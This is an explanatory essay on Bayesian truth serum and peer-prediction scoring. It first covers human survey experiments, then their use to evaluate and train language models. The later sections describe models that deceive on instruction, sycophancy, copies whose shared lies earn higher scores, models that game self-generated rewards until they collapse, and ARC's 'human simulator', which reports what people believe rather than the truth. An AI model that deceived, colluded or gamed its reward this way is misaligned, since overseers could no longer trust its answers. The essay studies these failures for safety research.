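In the first experiment, 133 people in university laboratories judged 72 items. The researchers told the truth serum group that a scoring method published in *Science* rewards honesty, and that the top-scoring third would get $25 each. They asked the comparison group for honest answers and gave $25 each to a random third. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

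The second experiment used 60 items and 117 students, who answered online. For each item, the truth serum group received $1.50 times the information score and saw the payment immediately, while the comparison group received a flat 25 cents. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was also 25 cents.

| Share of items that people claimed to recognise | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay and bonus | Truth serum | Truth serum and bonus |
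|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, made-up items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, made-up items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum made the most difference when people had a reason to exaggerate. It reduced claims about made-up items much more than claims about real ones, so people were not just answering "no" more often. In the first experiment, the truth serum group spent almost a minute longer on the survey, which suggests some of the improvement came from people answering more carefully.

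Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. Even with the truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment said they recognised "interjunction", which looks very much like "interjection".

The scores also depended on what the rest of the group did. In the first experiment's truth serum groups, claiming a made-up item scored far worse than denying it. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had only the 10-cent bonus, claiming a made-up item scored slightly better than denying it (0.23 compared with 0.08). The formula rewards exaggeration if enough people exaggerate and the others do not expect it.

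### Coins and dice

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) describes much larger tests on Mechanical Turk. In the first test, people flipped a coin five times and earned one cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 people in the comparison group reported tails 43% of the time. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would earn 50 cents. They reported tails 47% of the time, closer to the 50% expected from honest reports. Assuming nobody reported heads as tails, the share of tails misreported as heads fell from 14% to 6%.

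In the dice test, people rolled a die five times and earned one cent for each point they reported. One truth serum group saw the current information score beside each possible answer, while the other read only the announcement. The last column measures how far the reports were from an even spread over the six numbers. This value would be close to 5 if everyone were honest.

| Group | People | Distance from honest reports (chi-squared) |
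|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1,050 | 387 |
| Announcement, scores hidden | 1,010 | 148 |
| Announcement, scores visible | 947 | 101 |

Both truth serum groups were clearly more honest than the comparison group, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Some people in every group still reported five sixes, which has a 1 in 7,776 chance of being rolled.

People lied less in these tests, but the truth serum's incentive is very unlikely to be the reason. A person can't learn how other people's coins landed from her own coin, so by Zhang and Chen's theorem no payment based on the reports can make honesty strictly better for her. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, and took this as support for the theory. But people who lie may also expect others to lie, which would produce the same pattern.

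Visible scores could also make respondents look more honest than they are. If respondents expect too many sixes, low numbers score well. Someone who picks the highest-scoring number without rolling a die then brings the totals closer to an even spread.

### Embarrassing admissions

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about conduct that falls short of fraud but makes results less trustworthy, such as reporting only the studies that worked. Incentives for honesty increased admissions of these practices, especially those that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if the incentives overcame some people's reluctance to confess.

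Psychologists in the survey also judged how common each practice was and how honest others would be about it. John and colleagues used these answers to estimate that nearly all psychologists had engaged in some of the practices. Fiedler (2015) led a critique arguing that the questions could be misinterpreted. In a new survey, people reported whether they had ever used a practice and then how often they had repeated it, and the estimated prevalence was far lower. This weakens the original prevalence estimates more than the finding about incentives, which compares people who answered the same questions.

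A preregistered experiment published in 2025 found the opposite effect on admissions. Researchers asked 877 people online whether they agreed with ten statements, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the truth serum to increase agreement with views that people might be ashamed of, but average agreement, on a scale from 10 to 50, was about 23 with the truth serum and 25 without it. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show respondents that the scoring was real, made no clear difference.

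The truth serum may have made people more anxious to look good, since they had just read that an algorithm would judge their answers, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, many young respondents might not be ashamed to agree with the statement that younger people are usually more productive at work. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what people really thought.

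People may already answer less sensitive questions mostly honestly. Lehmann describes a 2022 experiment by Baillon and co-authors in which the truth serum did not change people's answers about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. When the survey form had an answer already selected, people in the truth serum group were slightly less likely to keep it.

### Voting to spend money

As another benchmark, economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they do when the money is real. People usually promise more than they give, which they call *hypothetical bias*. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Barrage and Lee (2010), whose experiment Lehmann reviews, asked students to vote on donations to two public goods.

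| Share voting to donate | Weaver and Prelec | Barrage and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 44% | 40% |
| Hypothetical | 76% | 81% |
| Hypothetical, with the truth serum | 47% | 66% |

The truth serum seems to have removed the bias in one experiment and less than half of it in the other. But Weaver and Prelec had fewer than 30 voters in a typical group, so the three-point difference between 47% and 44% has a margin of error of about 26 points. Both experiments are consistent with a partial effect.

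Barrage and Lee found that the truth serum worked only on women and on inexperienced respondents. It also worked no better than warning people about hypothetical bias before they voted. Other remedies use words alone, such as an oath to be honest or a reminder that money is limited. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 56 articles on remedies for surveys that ask people to choose between options, and found that the remedies generally reduce the bias. The truth serum's announcement could therefore plausibly have an effect of its own.

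### Incentive or announcement

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told people that honesty pays without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. He thinks it is effective, but that most supposed tests of the truth serum test only this method. He calls the evidence that the mechanisms themselves increase truth-telling "limited and generally weak", and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

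This criticism is correct whenever respondents neither know the formula nor see their scores while answering. If the organiser secretly replaced the scores with random numbers, respondents would have the same experience and give the same answers. Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the coin flips and the 2025 experiment's groups without a payment halfway through all have this limitation. In the vote on donations, for example, the final scores favoured voting to donate (0.35, compared with −0.10 for voting against), yet people voted to donate less often than without the truth serum. They had not seen these scores, so they must have responded to what the researchers told them.

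Only experiments with feedback can show whether the payments themselves matter. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people who had both the truth serum and the bonus became less likely to claim to recognise made-up items, by about 18 percentage points over 60 items. The comparison groups showed no such trend. The people with both earned 35 cents per item on average, whereas they would have earned 8 cents by claiming to recognise everything.

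In their third experiment, the researchers dropped the announcement. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents, and didn't ask them to be honest. After each item, people saw what each answer paid. These people claimed 19% of made-up items overall, compared with 24% under flat pay and 13% with the full truth serum in the second experiment. They improved with practice, and in the last quarter of the survey they claimed fewer made-up items than either of those groups, although only the difference from flat pay was statistically significant.

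This is the best evidence that the payments have an effect of their own, but it comes from very few people. The researchers took the scores from the second experiment, where they had told respondents that honesty pays. The third experiment therefore shows that people can learn to follow payments that punish false claims, but not that a group that hadn't been told this would produce such payments.

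In Weaver and Prelec's fourth experiment, people exaggerated less under the truth serum than after signing an oath to tell the truth. The 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, and some of the items were made up. Those who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the made-up items, compared with 21% for those under the truth serum. The truth serum group was told that honesty pays and also saw the payments, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but the oath alone clearly did not stop people from exaggerating.

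In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen tested whether the full truth serum has an effect beyond those of its parts. They asked 706 people in the UK seven questions from psychology and philosophy, such as whether torture is morally permissible. One group received basic pay. A second also predicted others' answers while giving their own, and a third could earn an extra £1 for the "quality" of their answers. The fourth received the full truth serum, which combined the predictions, a possible £1 and the announcement about honesty.

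An earlier study had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of these questions. In this experiment, answers to the seven questions did not differ significantly between the truth serum and basic pay, although one difference came extremely close to significance. The experiment was too small to detect minor effects reliably, and Schoenegger and Verheyen reserve judgement on whether researchers should use the method. Even a clear difference would have shown only that people answered differently, since nobody knows their real opinions.

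The researchers awarded bonuses in the group with the extra £1 by the same information scores as in the truth serum group, so the two groups differed only in the announcement and the timing of the predictions. Answers to two of the seven questions differed significantly in the main analysis, but that analysis treated one group's answers as an exact benchmark. Further tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups found no significant differences.

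### Whether the announcement has to be true

Weaver and Prelec think that respondents do not need to understand the formula if they believe that honesty pays on average, and that details might confuse them or encourage them to look for tricks. *Belief Elicitation* supports this with an experiment using a rule that rewards honesty whatever other people do. Participants had to report a probability they already knew. When they received full information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and they were most honest when they did not see the numbers behind them.

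An organiser who announces that honest answers earn more and then pays at random deceives respondents, even if the announcement alone is enough to make them honest. Psychologists have used a similar deception, a fake lie detector called the "bogus pipeline", to get honest answers. People who take many surveys might notice that honesty doesn't earn them more, and Lehmann warns that they could then stop trusting researchers. With a working mechanism, the organiser can make the same promise repeatedly and show people their scores.

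Lehmann replies that the usual promise is not true under the truth serum either. Its guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and he cites a 2019 study in which honest respondents did not earn the most. Researchers also commonly pay a fixed bonus to the top third, which creates another problem because the theorem is about average scores. Someone who expects to fall just short of the top third may do better by choosing an answer that could score either very high or very low.

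Lehmann therefore favours mechanisms that people can understand. In a 2021 experiment by Karger and co-authors, 1,284 people made ten forecasts. One group learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a team with an excellent record. This group was more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy, and about as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes. A 2025 study by Atanasov and co-authors found a similar benefit for forecasts of unlikely events when the organiser scored people against a combination of others' forecasts. These rules are easy to explain, but like output agreement, they work poorly when people have private knowledge.

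## Peer prediction as a test and a training reward for language models

A developer can score a language model's answers by one of these rules, then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model does not have to trust an announcement or understand a payment formula. Several models, or many answers sampled from one model, serve as the respondents. Each answer receives a score instead of money, which developers use to compare models or, as a *reward*, to train them.

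Developers of language models need such rules because, like surveyors, they cannot always check the answers they receive. When a model answers questions that they cannot answer themselves, they usually rely on human raters or another model to judge its answers, and both may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one.

### A small model as the expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which a source scores well if her answer helps an expert predict a target's answer. In the adapted version, the source and the target are *participant* models, and the expert is a separate model that can be much smaller.

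The prompt describes Alice (the source) and Bob (the target) to the expert as students who answered independently. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The program calculates the probability that the expert assigns to the text of Bob's actual answer, which usually includes several hundred words of reasoning. It then repeats the calculation without Alice's answers. Alice's score is the log probability with her answers minus the log probability without them, so the expert doesn't have to decide who is right.

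Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions from existing benchmarks in 85 subjects, using the known answers only to measure accuracy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, instructing one of them to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters and had received no special training for the task. They then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

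This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a judge's ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result shows that a very small expert can help separate honest answers from deceptive ones. But only one of the four copies had instructions to deceive, so honest answers were probably in the majority. The researchers also fixed the pairs before training began, so the model had no chance to find new kinds of answers that score well without being true. Qiu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the score withstands optimisation, but a stronger test would keep scoring the model's new answers as it learned.

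Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to compare models that had not been trained on them. With a 7B expert, the 405B version of Llama tended to score higher than the 70B version, which tended to score higher than the 8B version. The correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.66 in science and mathematics, but only 0.33 in other subjects. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that the correlation is higher in scientific subjects because priors differ less there.

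### Whether weaker experts do better

The paper claims that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. A model used as a judge did worse than guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size, and it generally separated honest from deceptive answers more clearly as the size gap grew.

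Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so an honest informant adds little, but a weak juror depends on the informant, so honest testimony helps and false testimony harms much more. Hotel guests likewise earned less from an expert who had stayed at the hotel herself. The argument must have a limit, though, because an expert that can't follow an answer at all learns nothing from it.

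More detailed tests in the appendix support only part of the claim. In one, the researchers gave the same model honest and deceptive instructions and counted how often the honest version scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. The last column averages results over six participant models with 0.36 to 7 billion parameters.

| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Average over six participant models |
|---|---|---|
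| SmolLM-360M | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 62% |

The small experts did about as well as the best large one, which is useful because small models are cheap to run and less likely to deceive. But results did not steadily improve as the experts got weaker, and the choice of model seems to matter more than its size.

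Another test measured how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. Among the experts, the correlation was highest with a 0.5B model (0.19) and negative with a 7B model (−0.16). The correlation for a 7B judge was 0.24, but most participants were smaller than 7B, which gave the judge an advantage it would lose against stronger models.

The comparison with a juror explains why a strong expert's scores would be less useful, but not why they would be higher for wrong answers. Wrong answers may score higher because an expert that already predicts the right answer gains little information from seeing it, while a wrong answer can help it predict that the target made the same mistake.

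Instructing a model to deceive is artificial, so Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with MisleadLM, a model that became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. Weaker experts again did better. The trend also held when participants came from different model families, and when half of them were deceptive.

### Different priors and groups of liars

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a prior over everyone's answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. A shared prior is unrealistic for models trained on different data. A 0.135B model also cannot exactly predict the distribution of an 8B model's answers.

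They therefore prove a second theorem for models whose priors differ but come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, and limits on how much the priors vary, a participant can gain at most a small amount ε by lying.

The theorem requires many participants and experts. It uses two measures of variation: how strongly participants' answers are associated, and how far the priors disagree. Suppose both measures equal 1, there are four possible answers, and the organiser wants to be 95% sure that lying gains no more than 0.1. The theorem then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not explain why four participants and one expert worked.

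Both theorems concern whether a single participant gains by lying, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not cover collusion. In an experiment reported in the appendix, they instructed one, two or three of four Llama-3.1-8B copies to deceive. With a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when there was one liar, but higher when there were two or three. With a 0.36B expert, honest answers scored higher with one or two liars, and the results were mixed with three.

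The researchers also compared each participant's score with the score it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty earned more overall in all three groups. Incentives depend on this comparison, but an evaluator who ranks participants by score would still sometimes rank the liars first.

These copies were the same model with the same instructions, so they probably told similar lies even though they had not planned anything together, and those similarities acted as a shared cue. Different models might learn similar habits from similar training data without anyone telling them to deceive.

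### The Bayesian truth serum over 64 samples

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) try to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They ask one model a true-or-false question, add a user's opinion about it, and sample 64 responses, which serve as the crowd. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage who would answer "true". The reward for each response is its total score under the Bayesian truth serum with β = 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards within the group and makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

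Samples from one model meet two of the truth serum's assumptions better than people do. They share a prior because they come from the same weights, and they are independent once the weights and the prompt are fixed. But the "state of the world" becomes the model's distribution of answers without outside pressure, rather than the fact the question is about. If the model is usually wrong, a sample that is honest in this sense will usually be wrong too.

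Suppose that 30% of samples would say "true" without pressure, but the user insists that the statement is true and 40% of samples follow the user regardless. The share saying "true" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. The information scores depend on what the samples predicted:

| Predicted share for "true" | Score for "true" | Score for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.19 | +0.34 |
| 58% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.37 | −0.36 |

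Training therefore reduces sycophancy only if the samples overestimate how many will agree with the user's opinion, and increases it if they underestimate this. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers get a higher reward than sycophantic ones on average over questions, if the group is very large and every sample makes the best prediction it can. They expected sycophancy to rise at first, while the predictions were still poor. It did in four of the five training runs that used parts of the truth serum, but each kind was run only once, so the rise could be due to chance.

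Their main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions that ChatGPT had drafted and the researchers had checked. They trained on 800 questions, used 100 to choose when to stop, and tested on the last 100. They asked each test question with and without the user's opinion. The answer changed 23% of the time before training and 4% after, and accuracy under pressure from the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Neither training nor the choice of stopping point used the correct answers.

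With 100 test questions, the 13-point gain in accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 points. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Which part of the reward does the work

The researchers then trained the same model with parts of the truth serum and with other rewards. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, on the ordinary test prompt, which asks only for an answer.

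| Reward | Change in flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correctness, using labels | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum, fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

When trained with the information score alone, the model collapsed to giving the same answer to every question when given the prompt it had trained with. To see how this can happen, suppose that all samples keep predicting 50%, while by chance 60% of them say "true". "True" then scores +0.18 and "false" −0.22, so training makes "true" more common. By the time 90% say it, the scores are +0.59 and −1.61, so training favors "true" even more strongly. The prediction score would normally stop this by making the predictions catch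 up with the answers.

The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score does not depend on a response's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training prompt includes the rule that answers more common than expected earn a reward, which might itself discourage agreement with the user. Alternatively, samples that give the majority answer may tend to predict the vote more accurately, so rewarding good predictions also reinforces that answer.

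The researchers tested neither explanation. None of their 26 training runs used random rewards, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the prompt and the training procedure. With so few test questions, the difference between the full reward and the prediction score alone could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of training can reduce sycophancy than it is for the theory's explanation of why.

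The comparison of mechanisms raises a similar doubt. Of the three, the robust truth serum has the strongest theoretical guarantee for a finite group, but it made the model more sycophantic. The peer truth serum has the weakest guarantee but worked about as well as the original.

Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the successful rewards worked because they score rarer answers higher, which helps honest samples when most of the group follows the user. But the robust version also scores each response against only two others instead of all 64, which makes its rewards much noisier. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that this noise alone could explain its failure.

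### Other models and the cost of training

The truth serum had much less effect on most other models. On Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, flips on the ordinary prompt rose by one to three points, well within what chance could produce. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve because its answers changed only 10% of the time before training.

On Phi-3-mini, flips fell by nine points, but the model later collapsed into giving the same answer every time. Such a model never flips under pressure, so the rule for when to stop training selected the collapsed version. The researchers replaced it by hand with an earlier version, which they chose using the correct answers.

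They also trained all five models on conversations in which a user objects over several turns. Each model then held its position longer on average, and the change was statistically significant for three of them. This result is more encouraging, but a model that never varied its answer would also score high on two of the three kinds of conversation.

The method takes a lot of computation because it generates 64 responses for every question. Fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced flips to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation. Using labels is therefore the better choice for a developer who has them, and Mytsyk and colleagues recommend their method only where labelled data is scarce.

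### Several models as one another's peers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Kong's determinant mechanism to three 7B models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. Over ten rounds, the method adjusts the probabilities that each judge initially gives to "correct" and "incorrect" in the direction that raises the judge's score. It does not change any model's weights. The judges then decide by majority.

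The table compares the results on four multiple-choice tests with those of the most accurate single judge before any adjustment, and with those of the best of four other majority-vote methods for combining the models.

| Test | Best single judge | Best other vote | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
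| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gain over other voting methods, which is about 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. Part of this gain arises because two poor judges can outvote a good one under those methods. The gains over the best single judge are 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, where each question has four options, every method did worse than random guessing.

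The proof that the judges' probabilities converge to honest reporting assumes that the judges start near honesty and stay there, and that within this region each judge's score curves so that it has a single peak. Because of these assumptions, the theorem can describe the honest equilibrium as unique, although the mechanism also has equilibria in which everyone always says "correct" or swaps the answers.

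The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues think this is natural because the models process questions separately. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found correlated answers, which shows that separate processing does not guarantee independent errors.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a peer score to decide how strongly to train each model on its own answers. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model's score, r, is the increase in the log probability that it gives to the reference once it has its own answer to go on. The weight of its training update is

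1 / (1 + exp(r/3)),

so a score of 0 gives a weight of 0.50, a score of 6 gives 0.12, and a score of −3 gives 0.73.

This reverses the usual reward, because a model trains most on the answers that are least informative about the reference. Feng and colleagues say this corrects answers that disagree with the group. But their training formula makes the model's own answer more likely, rather than the reference, so it is unclear how a larger weight corrects a wrong answer. Only the model that answers last trains on the reference, and the models regularly change positions in the answering order.

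Accuracy nevertheless rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. The gap between a model's ordinary answer and the best answer any of the models could pick from several attempts narrowed by 26–40%. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The models they were mainly compared with trained on other questions, so the comparison favours the peer method. Feng and colleagues leave performance on new questions to future work.

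Their theory describes training with two equations, one for each model's ability, s, and one for the quality of the group's answer, v:

ds/dt = α(1 − s)(v − s) whenever v is greater than s, and 0 otherwise,

dv/dt = β(1 − v) × (the ability of the best model).

Here α and β are positive constants. The paper proves that any model below the group's final quality catches up with it. But the second equation makes v rise towards 1 as long as at least one model has some ability, so in theory every model eventually becomes perfect. In the experiments, however, the gains levelled off after a few passes through the questions. The equations assume that the group's answer always improves, which is what a theory of self-training most needs to explain.

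### From an equilibrium to a trained model

An equilibrium theorem covers the case where a single respondent changes her reports. Changing one model's weights affects all 64 samples, and so also changes the standard used to score the next samples. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their theorem ranks honest answers above sycophantic ones but does not prove that training makes sycophancy less common.

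The hotel example shows why a model's starting point matters. Suppose a developer trains a model under the logarithmic version of peer prediction, and samples with signal h always report it. In the partial lie described earlier, samples with signal l report h with probability 0.23, and both answers have the same expected score. Honesty scores better below that probability, and lying scores better above it. A model that starts by misreporting 20% of its poor stays will therefore move towards honesty, while one that starts at 25% will move towards always reporting h. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the model will reach.

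A different mechanism can move the tipping point. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus and penalty, a sample's average score is 0.08ab, where a and b measure how closely the sample's reports and its peer's reports follow what each of them saw. As long as b is positive, raising a increases the score, so even a model that misreports half of its poor stays will move towards honesty. But if the model's reports start out negatively related to what it saw, the same reward pushes it towards always reporting the opposite.

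The truth serum also cannot distinguish honest answers from swapped ones. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the starting model to keep training from arriving at swapped answers. A model that can already follow instructions starts close to honesty, and to reach consistent swapping it would have to pass through mixtures of honest and swapped answers, which earn lower information scores. This argument is reasonable for plain factual questions but less reassuring for a model that has already learned to deceive, which is when a developer would most want the reward to help.

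Training also adds no knowledge to the starting model. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy fell by two points when the prompt left out the user's opinion, so the model got better at keeping its answers when a user gave an opinion, but not at finding correct ones. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if the model's beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the errors.

Rewards based on agreement can also keep rising while a model gets worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training that rewarded answers for matching the majority of the model's own samples. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the model learned to maximise the reward without solving the problems, and its performance suddenly collapsed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Co-rewarding* that collapse is a common problem when models generate their own rewards.

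The Bayesian truth serum does not reward a unanimous group in this way once its members also predict their unanimity. However, GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all 64 responses get the same score, GRPO has no differences to learn from, so the model's responses stay unanimous.

A developer would not notice the collapse from the average reward, because at β = 1 the scores always sum to zero, whether the samples are honest, sycophantic or unanimous. The number of flips doesn't reliably reveal it either, as the collapse of Phi-3-mini showed. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's answers still vary across questions, which needs no labels. This would catch a model that always answers "true", but not one that swaps "true" and "false" or repeats the same mistakes across samples. A developer still needs some questions with known answers to detect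 those failures.

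## A model's knowledge and its prediction of human belief

When developers check a model against known answers, those answers usually come from people. If people are wrong about a question, a model that predicts their beliefs will score better than one that has worked out the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an extreme version of this problem.

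Their example is an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A model called the *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

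The predictor can forecast this footage correctly only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. In that sense, it contains information that people watching the footage lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a model to report such information, which can be as simple as whether the diamond is still in the room.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Developers could add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They can train it only on cases that people understand, such as thefts so clumsy that anyone can see them on camera. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get all of these cases right:

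- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

If a thief hides the theft from the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is in place. The training score cannot distinguish the two models, because people cannot label such cases reliably and developers leave them out. If people mislabel some of the remaining cases, the simulator copies their mistakes and scores better.

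Better labels are of limited help. Developers could train the reporter on labels from someone who planned the theft herself, since she knows about tricks that an observer would miss. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. If AI assistants teach people more, the reporter can simulate these better-informed people. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on something nobody understood even with the assistants' help.

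Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the translator. Developers could penalise complexity, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But if the predictor's model of the world is much larger than a person's and organised very differently, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

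A penalty on computation can also fail. For example, a thief might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can already work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it would need more computation to work out whether the diamond really is safe.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to the main kinds of proposal. ARC wants a method that works in every case its researchers can imagine, so a counterexample shows that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

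Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable, even if it is false. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, any system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions must simulate the evaluator.

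The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce a simulator. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and real training methods may favour some solutions. But it shows that rewarding correct answers alone does not guarantee honesty.

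### Asking the model what people will say

A developer could adapt the truth serum's two questions by asking a model whether the diamond is in the room and what people who watch the footage will say.

The developer can check the model's forecast of what people will say even when nobody can check its answer about the diamond. The developer can show people the footage, ask them whether the diamond is in place, and score the forecast against their replies with a proper scoring rule. This works even if the footage fools them, because they can still report what they believe. If the model answers that the diamond is gone but forecasts that 95% of people will say it is in place, someone should inspect the vault.

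However, the gap does not show which report is true. The model may know about a theft that people cannot see, or it may have misread the situation while correctly predicting what people will say. Prelec's theorem does not settle this, because it compares a group's answers with the same group's forecasts and requires the forecasters to be uncertain about the vote. Here the model answers a question about the diamond but forecasts what other people will say, and its forecast may be perfect.

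A more basic difference is that the truth serum pays people to reveal a belief they already have, whereas training shapes what the reporter computes. A human simulator computes what a person would believe about the diamond and reports the result accurately, so it isn't hiding a belief of its own behind a false answer. In peer prediction terms, it reports its signal honestly, but its signal is human belief instead of the truth. The students who graded essays by length had the same choice between signals.

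Friedl and colleagues make a related comparison with auctions. A well-designed auction gives bidders a reason to reveal what an item is worth to them, because the winner actually receives it. But developers want a model to stay honest after training, when honest answers may not be rewarded.

Finding suitable peers is also difficult. Two copies of a reporter that read the same predictor have only one source of evidence and the same flaws, unlike two hotel guests, who have separate stays. The copies will therefore agree whether they are translators or simulators. Separately trained models are better peers, though they too can share mistakes.

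### A worked case

Peer scoring could favour simulators even when their errors are independent, as in the following example with invented figures. Suppose every question has two possible answers, each correct half the time, and people believe the correct one 90% of the time. Two translators each report the truth with a 10% chance of error. Two simulators each report what people believe with a 2% chance of error, because human belief is easier for them to predict than the truth.

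The organiser pays each reporter the mutual information between its answers and its peer's. This is measured here in *bits*, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If two reporters disagree with probability d, they share

1 + d log₂ d + (1 − d) log₂ (1 − d)

bits. The translators disagree on 18% of questions and the simulators on about 4%.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy where people are wrong | Shared information | Shared information, given human belief |
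|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 90% | 90% | 0.32 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Simulators | 88% | 2% | 0.76 bits | 0 |

Plain peer scoring rewards the simulators more than twice as much as the translators. A random check of answers would hardly distinguish the two, because nearly all the simulators' errors are on questions that people also get wrong.

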